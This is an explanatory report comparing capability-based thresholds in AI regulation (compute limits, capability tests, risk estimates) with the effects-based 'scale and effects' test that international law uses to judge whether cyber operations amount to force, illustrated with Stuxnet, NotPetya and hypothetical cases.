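# Effects-based and capability-based thresholds for triggering AI regulation

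## What is a regulatory threshold, and what can it measure?

A regulatory threshold is a line written into a rule that triggers a duty, a restriction or a permitted response when crossed. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) need thresholds because most AI models are harmless but a few might one day help someone kill a great many people, and a legislature has to decide which models its rules cover before anyone knows how those models will turn out.

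Regulatory thresholds fall into two broad kinds. An effects-based threshold measures harm, such as deaths, destruction or financial loss. International law mainly uses this kind to decide whether a cyber operation between states amounts to a use of force, based on whether its scale and effects match those of a conventional attack. A capability-based threshold applies earlier and measures what a model can do or how much computation went into training it. Most AI laws and company safety policies use this kind. Both are meant to track catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, though statutes set their own numerical definitions.

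*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a "simple decision rule". Regulators compare a quantity with a fixed value and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such rules are common outside AI. US labour law exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping, and a US bank becomes "systemically important" at $250 billion in assets. A bank that grows from $249 billion to $250 billion changes very little, but its supervision changes. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary in this way when the underlying risk varies smoothly.

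### Four jobs

Thresholds do at least four different jobs in law, and a measure that suits one can be useless for another.

The most basic use of a regulatory threshold is to determine who a law covers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a high-compute "frontier model" (roughly, a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time). The law also defines a narrower class of "large frontier developers" (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

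A threshold can also trigger a duty for someone the law already covers. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, and a state office must set up a channel for reports of "critical safety incidents". The incident threshold is separate from the one that determines which developers are covered, so a developer can be covered for years without having to report an incident unless one occurs.

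A threshold can also permit an emergency response that would otherwise be prohibited. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, an armed attack permits a state to use force in self-defence. The nearest AI equivalent is a forced pause in development, and papers disagree about what should trigger it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a limit on training computation, arguing that tests for dangerous skills cannot find failures nobody has thought to test for. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would use computation only as a first filter and let measured capabilities trigger fast responses such as pausing.

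Finally, a threshold can help determine liability. Under *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, a nuclear plant operator loses certain defences in court if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares such an occurrence, though the operator can still contest the injury, its cause and its size. To declare one, the Commission must find that radiation or radioactive material offsite reached a substantial level, and that substantial damage followed or is probable. Damage is substantial if, for instance, five or more people offsite die or are hospitalised within 30 days, or if the damage totals $5 million or more. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the best-known reactor accident in American history, did not qualify because the Commission found that it did not meet the radiation criterion. The Commission made no explicit finding on damage.

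Looking backwards like this works for a liability rule but usually not for a coverage rule, because a developer that learns only after release that the law applies to it can no longer change how it handled its training data.

### Before the harm or after it

Lawyers call intervention before harm ex ante and intervention after harm ex post. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) distinguishes three stages at which the state can intervene. It can prevent an act, as when it refuses to let a nuclear plant operate. It can punish an act whether or not it causes harm, as when it fines a hotel for having no sprinklers before any fire has broken out. Or it can intervene only after harm occurs, as tort law does.

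Two of his considerations matter a good deal for AI, and they pull in opposite directions. The less the state knows about how dangerous an act is, compared with the people doing it, the better it does to wait, because harm is itself evidence of danger. Since AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, that favours acting late. (It favours it less if the developers do not know either.)

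The other consideration is whether people have enough assets for a sanction to deter them. In Shavell's example, an act gains someone 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing a harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the person should not do it. But if the state waits for harm and then takes what the person has, the threat deters only someone who owns at least 500, because 10 percent of 500 is the 50 they stand to gain. A fine of 100 that is certain to follow the act deters anyone with at least 50. If the harm is instead 1,000,000 with a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected harm is still 100, but the assets needed for the threat of liability to work rise from 500 to 500,000. The fine works as well as before. Catastrophic risks resemble this second case, because few companies could pay for the harm caused by a pandemic.

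### The chain from inputs to effects

Before an AI model could help cause a catastrophe, someone would have to buy or rent chips and run them for months to train a model with a dangerous skill. Someone with a motive would then get access to the model and meet weak defences, and people would die. A rule can apply at any point in that sequence.

A threshold can measure the inputs to AI development, chiefly money and computing power. A compute threshold counts the total floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, rather than the number performed per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, ten thousand such chips would take about a year to reach 10^26 operations, a figure that recurs in American AI rules.

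The next type, a capability threshold, names something a model can do, such as giving real help in making a biological weapon. Checking whether a model has crossed it requires testing the model. Further along the range, a risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and severity of a harm. US aviation rules, for example, limit certain catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight-hours. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that limits on misuse should start from expected harm and account for how a developer releases the model. Thresholds at the far end of the range measure actual effects.

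"Capability-based" here covers both compute thresholds and capability thresholds, because both apply before harm occurs and legislators mostly use compute as a stand-in for capability. Compute is the number of operations used to train a model, which a developer can work out from its training plans. A capability is a property of the finished model, and people can disagree about whether a test has found it.

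Measuring at the early points has practical advantages. Bommasani and colleagues list three criteria for any measure: when it first becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on all three. Developers estimate it before training to budget, the arithmetic is simple, and the companies that rent out the chips can verify usage without seeing the model's design. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and effects appear after release, sometimes long after.

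Compute is only loosely connected to harm. Heim and Koessler describe the connection in three steps: more compute tends to lower a model's "loss", its error in predicting data; lower loss tends to go with greater capability; and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. None of these steps is reliable. Some skills appear abruptly as loss falls, and performance on a few tasks has worsened with scale before improving again. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to do harm and how well society can cope. A capability threshold avoids the first two steps but still relies on the third, which is why *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that such thresholds mostly measure whether harm is possible and often leave out the circumstances that make it likely.

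Earlier points are generally easier to measure in advance but less closely tied to harm. However, a risk estimate is probably the hardest of the four to get right, harder than counting deaths afterwards, because it requires a forecast of what strangers will do. Some measures also fall between the points. The European Union singles out online platforms with 45 million monthly users, a figure that measures how many people a failure could reach but not whether one will happen. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that such usage figures can measure risk well but may be difficult to collect, while compute can be measured reliably but may be a poor guide to risk.

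Heim and Koessler propose matching the regulatory burden to the quality of the measure. A crude measure should trigger light, reversible duties, such as notifying a regulator or running tests, while a better one can justify costly safeguards. They add that tort and criminal law should not depend on compute.

### Proxies, and how a rule drifts from its purpose

A proxy is a quantity that a rule uses in place of the thing its makers care about. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a proxy for safe driving. Some people drive safely at 60 and others drive dangerously at 40, but a rule that just said "drive safely" would be far harder to obey or enforce, so most legislatures accept these errors.

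A regulatory threshold can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless case that the rule catches, and a false negative is a dangerous case that it misses. Legal theorists call a rule with many false positives overinclusive and one with many false negatives underinclusive. Which error is worse depends on what the rule triggers. A false positive creates some paperwork under a notification rule, but it could start a war under a rule that permits armed force.

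A proxy that works at first can also stop working later. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI research, where a system that learns to maximise a score may do so in ways its designers never wanted.

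The article's most instructive case for AI is the American export control on supercomputers. In the 1990s the US government tried to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It set the threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in 1991 any machine that could exceed 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer. Computers made outside the United States were soon improving so fast that the controls hurt American exporters while denying foreign buyers less and less. The Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then raised it three times in 2000, ending at 85,000, more than 400 times the original figure.

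The rule worked well at first, but it began producing false positives as commercially available computers caught up with each limit. In the late 1990s, engineers began linking ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. This added false negatives, because a buyer could put together a machine above any limit from parts that were all below it. No figure would have worked after that, but the rule stayed in force until 2006, when the government changed the metric. Bommasani and colleagues want AI regulators to have the power from the outset to replace a measure, not only adjust its value.

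Capability tests can also become less reliable over time. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that metrics degrade once people optimise for them, so replacing each degraded test with a better one treats a general problem as a series of local ones. If a duty starts at a certain score, developers have a reason to score just below it. General tests can also miss narrow dangers from the start. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a system trained on particular kinds of data might have dangerous skills in one area and still do badly on broad benchmarks.

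### Two models and four lines

An invented example helps compare the four kinds of threshold. One company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model that translates and summarises documents. Specialists examine it and find it useless to anyone planning an attack. Another company makes a small model by distillation, which means training it on a bigger model's outputs so that it gains much of that model's skill with little compute. Like the bigger model, the small one can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen, though its own training took only 10^23 operations.

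| Line | Large harmless model | Small dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute: 10^26 operations | Catches it, before training begins | Misses it |
| Capability: real help with a biological weapon | Clears it, after testing | Catches it after training, if someone tests it well |
| Estimated risk: one expected death a year | Clears it, after an assessment | Depends on the release plan and the estimate |
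| Actual effects: mass casualties | Has nothing to catch | Catches it only after an attack |

The compute threshold misclassifies both models, although misclassifying the large one does little harm if the only consequence is a round of tests. The capability threshold classifies both correctly in principle. In practice, testers can fail to elicit a skill the model has, and proving that a model lacks a skill is harder than showing that it has one.

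Suppose analysts think that letting anyone download the small model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 50,000 people. That comes to five expected deaths a year, well over the risk line. If the company keeps the model on its own servers and screens its users, the chance might drop to 1 in a million and the expected deaths to 0.05 a year, well under the line. The same model needs safeguards in one case and not in the other, which seems right. But if the analysts had overstated the first probability by a factor of ten, the true figure would be 0.5 expected deaths a year, and the downloadable version would also fall under the line. Such an attack has never happened, so nobody has the data to rule out an error of that size.

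The effects-based threshold does not distinguish between the two models until someone misuses the small one. It then correctly classifies the small model as the dangerous one, provided investigators can show that the attacker used it.

Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators use the thresholds in sequence, applying the compute threshold first and then running capability tests on any model that exceeds it. This works well for the large model, since the company notifies the regulator, runs the tests and continues its work. The small model is never tested because it falls below the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous and leave part of that problem to other regulation. A legislature could instead count the large model's compute toward the small model's total, but Bommasani and colleagues warn that distillation makes the accounting complex.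 A company that had copied a rival's model without permission would also have a strong incentive not to disclose where its training data came from.

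## How did international law come to judge cyber force by its effects?

The law on the use of force between states probably contains the most developed effects-based threshold in any field. The states that wrote it in 1945, however, mostly classified hostile acts by the means a government used. Lawyers turned to effects half a century later, when computers let governments destroy things abroad without sending soldiers or explosives.

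### Two terms without definitions

Two thresholds in the United Nations Charter matter for cyber operations. Article 2(4) prohibits member states from threatening or using force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". Article 51 allows a state to defend itself, with help from allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures.

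The UN Charter does not define "force" or "armed attack", but other passages give some clues to their meaning. The preamble refers to "armed force". Article 41 lists measures "not involving the use of armed force" that the Security Council can order, such as cutting off trade or interrupting postal, telegraphic and radio communications. Article 42 covers action by air, sea or land forces, including blockades. A complete trade embargo can deprive a country of the same goods as a naval blockade, but the Charter lists only the blockade among the military measures.

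The negotiating history supports the same conclusion. At the founding conference in San Francisco, Brazil proposed extending Article 2(4) to economic coercion, and the delegates rejected the proposal 26 to 2. Many African and Asian governments argued for a similar extension while the General Assembly was drafting its 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states. Most Western governments resisted, and the declaration left the disagreement unresolved. The usual reading is still that "force" means armed force, but this doesn't settle what makes force "armed".

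### Instrument, target or effects

One way to classify a cyber operation is by its instrument, meaning whether the attacker used a weapon. Lawyers had classified everything else in roughly this way. A government that sends troops over a border uses force, but one that stops buying its neighbour's grain does not, even if the lost sales do more damage than the troops.

Michael Schmitt, an American law professor whose 1999 article on computer attacks shaped much of the later thinking on the subject, described the instrument as a shorthand for consequences. Armed force nearly always kills people or destroys things, and does so quickly, while economic pressure seldom does. It is also much easier to establish that an army has crossed a border than to add up the harm that followed. The shorthand was sometimes inaccurate. Schmitt thought a brief border incursion probably threatened international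 peace less than the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 did, but the law on force prohibited only the incursion. He accepted such errors for the sake of a clear rule.

Computer attacks made it much harder to define force by the weapon used, because malicious code can do almost anything from knocking a university network offline for an afternoon to bursting an oil pipeline. The fact that an attacker used code is therefore very little guide to the harm. If code never counts as a weapon, a state can crash airliners with it without using force, but if it always counts, every nuisance is a use of force. The idea that a weapon must release kinetic energy was already hard to defend, since nobody doubted that poison gas was a weapon.

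Another approach would classify the operation by its target, so that any hostile intrusion into critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a banking system, counts as force. This would appeal to defenders because they could apply the rule as soon as they found an intruder, without waiting for damage.

But spies break into the same networks. Someone copying files from an electricity company and someone preparing to shut it down may look identical for months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024), espionage is not a use of force under international law, however invasive, unless agents physically enter the other state's territory without consent. A test based only on the target would make much ordinary spying unlawful force, and perhaps grounds for a military response.

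A test based on the target would also miss some harmful operations. Norway's government has suggested that a cyber operation that destroys stockpiles of Covid-19 vaccine could be a use of force, but few lists of critical infrastructure drawn up before 2020 probably included vaccine freezers. Lawyers still consider the target, but only as one factor among several.

Under an effects test, a cyber operation counts as force if it causes the sort of harm that conventional force causes. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, found that every state that has addressed the question takes this approach. The Dutch and German governments both hold that an operation's effects matter and its means do not. The test remains usable as technology changes because it doesn't depend on how the harm is caused. Its disadvantage is that it usually can't be applied until the harm has occurred,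 although lawyers can reduce this problem a little. Australia, for example, counts consequences that an attacker intended or could reasonably have expected, so an operation that fails by luck might still qualify.

### Nicaragua and nuclear weapons

The phrase "scale and effects" comes from a 1986 judgment by the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. In the early 1980s the United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan waters. The United States argued that it was helping to protect El Salvador, whose own rebels had received weapons through Nicaragua. The court therefore had to decide what counts as an armed attack.

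The judges separated the "most grave" forms of force, which are armed attacks, from less grave ones. They held that a government commits an armed attack when it sends irregular fighters into another country if the operation's "scale and effects" would have made it an armed attack, rather than a "mere frontier incident", had regular troops carried it out.

Under the ruling, supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support did not amount to an armed attack, so even a proven flow of arms from Nicaragua's government to El Salvador's rebels would not have justified an armed American response. This left a gap between the two Charter thresholds, in which a state can be the victim of unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force.

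The judges reasoned differently about the lower threshold, the use of force. They found that arming and training the contras was a use of force against Nicaragua, while giving them money was unlawful intervention but not a use of force. Rebels can buy weapons with money, so funding them can lead to as many deaths as arming them. The distinction therefore depends on the kind of help a government gives and hardly at all on the harm that results.

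A decade later, the International Court of Justice (1996) gave an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. It observed that the Charter's provisions on force mention no particular weapons and apply to "any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed".

Cyber lawyers have relied on that sentence ever since to answer the objection that the Charter does not cover malicious code because such code was unknown in 1945. But the sentence does not settle whether an operation that breaks nothing and injures no one counts as force, and nearly all the difficulty with cyber operations lies there. The court had no reason to consider such operations, because the case concerned nuclear weapons and nobody at the hearing doubted that dropping one is force.

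### Schmitt's article and Koh's speech

Schmitt's 1999 article began with the easy cases. According to a later summary by the National Academies, he argued that coercion counts as "armed" because of its direct results, whether or not it involves kinetic energy. By this test, an attacker who deliberately bursts a pipeline, or cuts power to a hospital that has no generators, has used armed force.

For the harder cases, he proposed that lawyers check whether the consequences of a computer attack more closely resembled those of armed force or those of economic or political pressure. By his account, the consequences of armed force tend to be more severe, immediate, direct and invasive, and easier to measure, and the law presumes that violence is illegitimate.

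He tried this on two examples. In the first, hackers disable a busy air traffic control system in terrible weather, and an airliner crashes. This counts as force on almost every point. In the second, they disrupt a university network to slow down military research. This does not count as force. Nobody is hurt, and any loss on a future battlefield depends on whether the researchers can recover their data, whether other laboratories are working on the same problem, and whether the project would have received funding.

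Schmitt noted that many people who had thought about the problem leaned toward a simpler method, which was to look only at how severe the harm was. He rejected it because it would have amounted to a new rule. States had agreed in 1945 to prohibit force, not everything that causes serious harm. He thought governments would more readily accept a test that reproduced the existing boundary for cyber operations.

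The American government stated its position publicly in September 2012, at a conference of military lawyers at Fort Meade. The State Department's Legal Adviser, Koh (2012), said in *International Law in Cyberspace* that cyber activities that "proximately result in death, injury, or significant destruction" would probably count as a use of force. In law, "proximately" means through a sufficiently close causal link. His examples were triggering a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a populated area and interfering with air traffic control so that planes crash. He argued that the law should treat a cyber attack like a bomb or missile if it does the same physical damage.

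Koh was clearest about physical destruction. For other events, he listed effects as one factor alongside the context, who acted, the target and its location, and the intent. He also restated an unusual American view, that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence. On that view, the gap that the judges left in 1986 does not exist, and the same threshold determines both whether an operation is prohibited and whether an armed reply is permitted.

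### The Tallinn Manual and the borrowed test

Cyber operations against Estonia in 2007 caught government lawyers unprepared. A NATO-affiliated research centre in Tallinn then asked a group of experts, directed by Schmitt, to work out how existing law applied to such operations. The first Tallinn Manual appeared in 2013 and a larger second edition in 2017. Under Rule 11 of the first edition (Rule 69 of the second), a cyber operation counts as a use of force if its "scale and effects" match those of a conventional operation that would count as one.

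The Congressional Research Service describes the manual as an academic text and "as such nonbinding". Only states can make international law, by signing treaties or by acting consistently in the belief that the law requires it. More than fifty states and international organisations commented unofficially on drafts of the second edition, but commenting did not commit them to anything. Rule 69 carries weight because many governments have since adopted it or something close to it. Pakkam examined the positions of 39 states, NATO and the African Union for the Lieber Institute's *The Evolving Interpretation of the Use of Force in Cyber Operations* (2024) and found none that contested the test.

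The experts knowingly borrowed their test from a higher threshold. The judges in the Nicaragua case used "scale and effects" to identify armed attacks, the gravest uses of force. Rule 69 sets the same test for whether something is a use of force at all. In the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*, Schmitt quotes the experts as finding the approach "equally useful" for the lower threshold. They reasoned that every armed attack is also a use of force, so one method should work for both.

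That choice is reasonable, but it does not quite follow, because a test that separates large attacks from small ones need not separate small attacks from things that are not attacks. Rule 69 does not settle where force begins, because it defines cyber force by comparison with non-cyber force, which the Charter leaves undefined. The comparison works well when someone blows up a pipeline by computer, since blowing one up by conventional means would clearly count as force. It helps much less when an operation has no obvious conventional equivalent.

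The experts also relied on the finding about the contras. They reasoned that if arming and training guerrillas is force, then an operation can be force without itself destroying anything, and giving a rebel group malware and training in its use would qualify. But that finding was not about scale or effects, so it fits rather awkwardly under a rule that makes them the test.

In *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law*, Schmitt (2017) called the "scale and effects" standard for armed attacks accurate as law but "of little practical use". At the lower threshold, the experts could not agree on a bright line for operations that cause neither damage nor injury. They offered a list of factors that states might consider.

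### Eight factors and one blackout

The list in the first manual has thirteen entries, including the political climate and the attacker's record of earlier operations. The US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard adopted eight of them in 2022, and Denmark has endorsed the same eight as useful reference points.

A hypothetical operation shows how they work. A military intelligence unit spends eight months breaking into the control network of a regional power grid in a neighbouring country. The network has no connection to the internet. At six o'clock on a mild October morning, the unit opens the circuit breakers, and two million people lose power for 30 hours. Engineers find no damaged equipment. Hospitals run on generators, and nobody can attribute a death to the blackout. Economists estimate the losses at between €200 million and €600 million.

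*Severity* is the only factor that can decide on its own whether an operation is a use of force. Physical harm to people or property is enough, and mere inconvenience never is. Between those points, an operation is more likely to count as force the more it affects critical national interests. The October blackout falls in this middle range. Norway's government has suggested that sabotaging a power grid could be a use of force if it severely disrupts the functioning of the state, but many governments have taken no position on operations that destroy nothing.

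*Immediacy* is how soon the consequences arrive. Slow harm leaves time to negotiate or limit the damage, which is partly why trade disputes worry people less than air raids. Here the lights went out within seconds of the command, so this factor points strongly towards force.

*Directness* concerns the length of the causal chain. Only one step separates the command from the blackout. The financial losses are further along the chain, since they depend on which firms had generators and how quickly customers came back.

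Under *measurability*, an act is more likely to count as force when its consequences are easy to identify and quantify. The grid operator knows exactly how many customers lost power and for how long, while the economists' upper estimate is three times their lower one. This factor is a little odd because it gives less weight to harm that is hard to prove, even if that harm is very great.

*Invasiveness* is how far the operation intrudes into the other state, and breaking into a well-protected system counts for more. Eight months inside an isolated control network is about as invasive as a cyber operation gets. But invasiveness alone can't make an operation a use of force, because the unit would have been spying if it had only read files for those months and then left.

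*Military character* concerns how closely the operation is connected to military activity. A military unit carried out the shutdown, but no troops were moving at the time. The connection would be much stronger if the blackout had disabled air-defence radar on the eve of an invasion.

*State involvement* ranges from operations a government conducts itself to those in which it only plays some part. This case is at the high end of that range. Article 2(4) also covers only acts that the law attributes to a state, so a criminal gang acting alone could cause the same blackout without violating it.

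*Presumptive legality* rests on the principle that international law permits whatever it does not forbid. Propaganda, espionage and economic pressure are presumed legal, while sabotage that cuts off a neighbouring country's electricity is not.

Most of the factors point towards force, and a lawyer advising the victim would probably say that the neighbour had used it, though she could not be certain. The US Navy concedes in its guidance that there is "no single formula", and Schmitt and Pakkam explain that the weight of each factor depends on the circumstances. If the same blackout struck in January and killed people who relied on ventilators at home, severity would probably decide the case almost by itself. If it lasted ten minutes, it would only be an inconvenience and would probably not count as force, however invasive the operation was.

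### A mixed test

Of the eight factors, only severity measures harm. Immediacy and directness describe how the harm comes about, and measurability describes how well anyone can establish it. The other four factors are invasiveness, military character, state involvement and presumptive legality. They describe what the attacker did, who the attacker was and the existing legal status of that kind of act, rather than its effects.

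These facts can change the answer even when the effects stay the same. Suppose the neighbouring government never touches the control network, but its state-owned power company, which supplies the region's electricity, stops exporting at six o'clock on the same October morning. Two million people still lose power for 30 hours, and the economists produce the same estimates. Severity, immediacy and measurability are unchanged, and a government is still responsible. But nobody has broken into anything, no military unit took part, and refusing to trade is presumptively lawful. Most lawyers would call this economic coercion. It might break a supply contract or the separate rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but on the traditional view it would not be a use of force, even in January and even if people died.

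The effects test therefore still depends partly on the instrument used. Schmitt based his factors on the typical differences between armed force and economic pressure because he wanted the results to match the boundary that governments already accepted. A test based on harm alone would treat the two October blackouts alike, and it would also cover the economic coercion that the delegates in San Francisco voted to leave out.

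## How well has the effects test worked for cyber operations?

Governments now agree almost unanimously that the effects of a cyber operation determine whether it is a use of force. They agree much less about which effects count. No victim state appears ever to have formally accused another state of using force through a cyber operation.

### What governments have said

By mid-2024, more than 30 states had published their views on how international law applies to cyber operations, according to Just Security's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law*. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea issued positions in 2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a survey by the lawyers Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, who found that 17 of the 32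 NATO allies had individual positions by early 2026 and ten more had only a joint European Union declaration.

No government disputes that a cyber operation can count as a use of force if it kills or injures people or causes extensive physical damage. Even Iran and Israel largely agree on this. Israel gives the example of hacking a railway so that trains collide, and Poland gives the example of permanently damaging a power plant.

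Governments begin to disagree over operations that cause no physical damage. Some of these cause a loss of function, where a system stops working but its hardware is intact. Others mainly cause financial loss. The official texts in CCDCOE's *Use of force*, a page kept by the research centre behind the Tallinn Manual, and those that Schmitt and Pakkam collected show how widely six governments differ.

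| Government | Loss of function, no physical damage | Economic damage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Counts damage to a state's "functioning" | Not addressed directly |
| France | Can be force, depending on the circumstances | Can be force, and even an armed attack |
| Netherlands | Not addressed directly | "Cannot be ruled out" as force if very serious |
| Norway | Could be force if it severely disrupts the state | May be force if widespread and destabilising |
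| Italy | "Controversial", though there is a case for including it | Not addressed directly |
| United States | Not addressed directly; its examples are physical | Not addressed directly |

Most of these statements are very cautious. A government that "cannot rule out" calling a cyber operation a use of force has not committed itself to anything. Finland has said that the collapse of a state's financial system "merits further consideration", and that nobody can set a precise quantitative threshold for an armed attack. Legal advisers therefore have no fixed number of casualties or amount of financial loss to compare an operation with.

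The United States holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that has publicly taken this view of cyber operations. If the United States accepted that economic damage can be force, it would also have to accept that economic damage can justify an armed reply. France avoids this problem at the lower threshold, because it can call an operation a use of force without saying that it justifies an armed reply.

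### Estonia, Stuxnet and NotPetya

In late April 2007, Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. For about three weeks afterwards, attackers operating mostly from Russia flooded the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic until many stopped responding. One large bank put its losses at $1 million or more. The attacks injured nobody and damaged no equipment.

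If force requires physical harm, the cyber operations against Estonia did not qualify. The first Tallinn Manual's experts agreed that the operations fell short of an armed attack, but whether they met the lower threshold of a use of force was more contentious. Schmitt wrote a few years after the events that the operations, taken together, had arguably met that lower threshold if Russia was legally responsible for them. Estonia never formally claimed that they had.

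The clearest case is Stuxnet, malware that security researchers disclosed in June 2010. It had reached the machines controlling uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, where it changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, though Iran's president admitted only to problems with a limited number. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, 2025) describes Stuxnet as arguably a joint American and Israeli operation, but neither government has acknowledged it.

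Stuxnet physically destroyed equipment, so it was a use of force under the effects test, and the Tallinn experts unanimously agreed. They disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack. Some thought the damage was severe enough to make it one, unless the attackers could justify it as self-defence against a coming Iranian attack. Iran did not formally call Stuxnet a use of force.

NotPetya began on 27 June 2017, when attackers sent malware to Ukrainian companies through an update to popular accounting software. The malware scrambled data beyond recovery and spread around the world within hours. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and a White House assessment put the total damage at about $10 billion. In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military. Britain accused Russia of disregarding Ukraine's sovereignty but did not accuse it of using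 force.

The disagreement between governments matters most for NotPetya. The attack did little physical damage, so on a strictly physical reading it was not force, regardless of its financial cost. On the French or Norwegian reading, it is a strong candidate. NotPetya is much harder to classify as force than Stuxnet, although it almost certainly did far more financial damage. The second Tallinn Manual came out a few months before NotPetya, so its experts never gave a joint view on the attack, and lawyers were still debating both operations in 2021.

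Delerue wrote in *Cyber Operations and the Prohibition of the Threat of Force* (2014) that no state or international organisation had called a cyber operation a threat or use of force. Brazil's government said in 2021 that, as far as was generally known, no state had still claimed that a cyberattack broke the rule against using force. Brazil took this lack of precedent as a reason to be careful with analogies between cyber and conventional attacks.

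Governments may have been silent partly because the threshold is high and most operations fall below it, as Germany says of the "vast majority". But that doesn't explain the silence about Stuxnet, which crossed the threshold on almost any reading. Iran may have preferred not to publicize the damage or face pressure to respond. Either way, governments have agreed on a test without showing how they would apply it to a disputed case. Their position papers are evidence of what they believe the law is, but the papers mostly describe hypothetical disasters.

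### Slow harm, small harm and unknown attackers

An effects test depends on someone noticing the effects. The centrifuges that Stuxnet damaged at Natanz failed over a period of months, and machines of that type often broke down anyway. Iran therefore did not know for some time that it had been the target of a possible use of force.

Australia is willing to count intended or reasonably expected consequences, but this helps only once investigators have the malware and can work out what its makers built it to do. Two of the eight factors in the last section, immediacy and directness, give less weight to slow and indirect harm, which gives a legal advantage to attackers who can wait.

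Many small operations may also do serious damage together even if none meets the threshold alone. The law handles this problem fairly well. The Tallinn experts agreed that a victim can add incidents together if they are related, come from the same originator or from several acting in concert, and jointly reach the necessary scale and effects. France and Singapore take the same view, and NATO declared in 2023 that a "cumulative set" of malicious activities could amount to an armed attack.

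Suppose one intelligence service stops the pumps at 40 small waterworks over a year, each for two days. No single outage looks like an attack, but together they might. To count them together, the victim needs convincing evidence that the same service caused them all, which is harder to find for 40 minor incidents than for one disaster. The harms must also be of a kind that counts toward an attack, so 400 data thefts are still espionage, however much harm they do in total.

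Attribution is difficult even for a single large operation. Under Article 2(4), investigators have to connect the operation to a state, through either its own agencies or a private group acting on its "instructions, direction, or control". The United States has pointed out that attackers can pose as someone else or make an operation appear to come from elsewhere. Nearly eight months passed between NotPetya and the public accusations against Russia. A state may use force in self-defence only when necessary, and after eight months the attack may already be over.

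Supporters of the effects test can fairly reply that any rule about what states may do to each other requires attribution. But attribution is harder for cyber operations than for a tank attack, where it is usually clear which state is responsible. Most of the Tallinn experts would have allowed self-defence against groups with no state behind them, which removes part of the difficulty. Brazil rejects this, partly because uncertain attribution would make it hard to check whether a state was abusing the right to self-defence.

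Another criticism is that governments benefit from leaving the threshold vague. Hurel and Mott recommend a balance between "strategic ambiguity" and credible signals about red lines. The usual argument for ambiguity is that publishing the threshold lets attackers know exactly how far they can go. However, *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (2025) argues that international law has indirectly helped to create a "gray zone" of aggression below the level of armed force, where victims often tolerate losses because they fear escalation. Attackers could still stay just below a sharper threshold, but victims would know whether an attack had crossed it.

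Vagueness can also make retaliation easier. O'Meara (2025) warns in *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context* that unclear limits on defensive responses give states more leeway to use force. This warning concerns the size of the response, but an unclear threshold probably has a similar effect.

Governments seem to be in no hurry to decide when a cyber operation violates another state's sovereignty, its authority over its own territory. In 2016 the US State Department's Legal Adviser said that American lawyers were still studying this. Visek (2024), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, speaking as acting Legal Adviser, said that the United States "continues to study the question". A government that runs such operations itself may not be eager to settle the question.

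### Access planted for later use

The effects test works least well for dangers that have not yet produced any effect. In May 2023, Microsoft described a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that it calls Volt Typhoon. In February 2024, three US agencies (CISA, the FBI and the NSA) said the group had broken into American critical infrastructure and was trying to keep long-term access so that it could disrupt or destroy systems in a future crisis (Rafati, *Volt Typhoon*). The agencies found that it had been inside some networks for at least five years. China denies the accusation.

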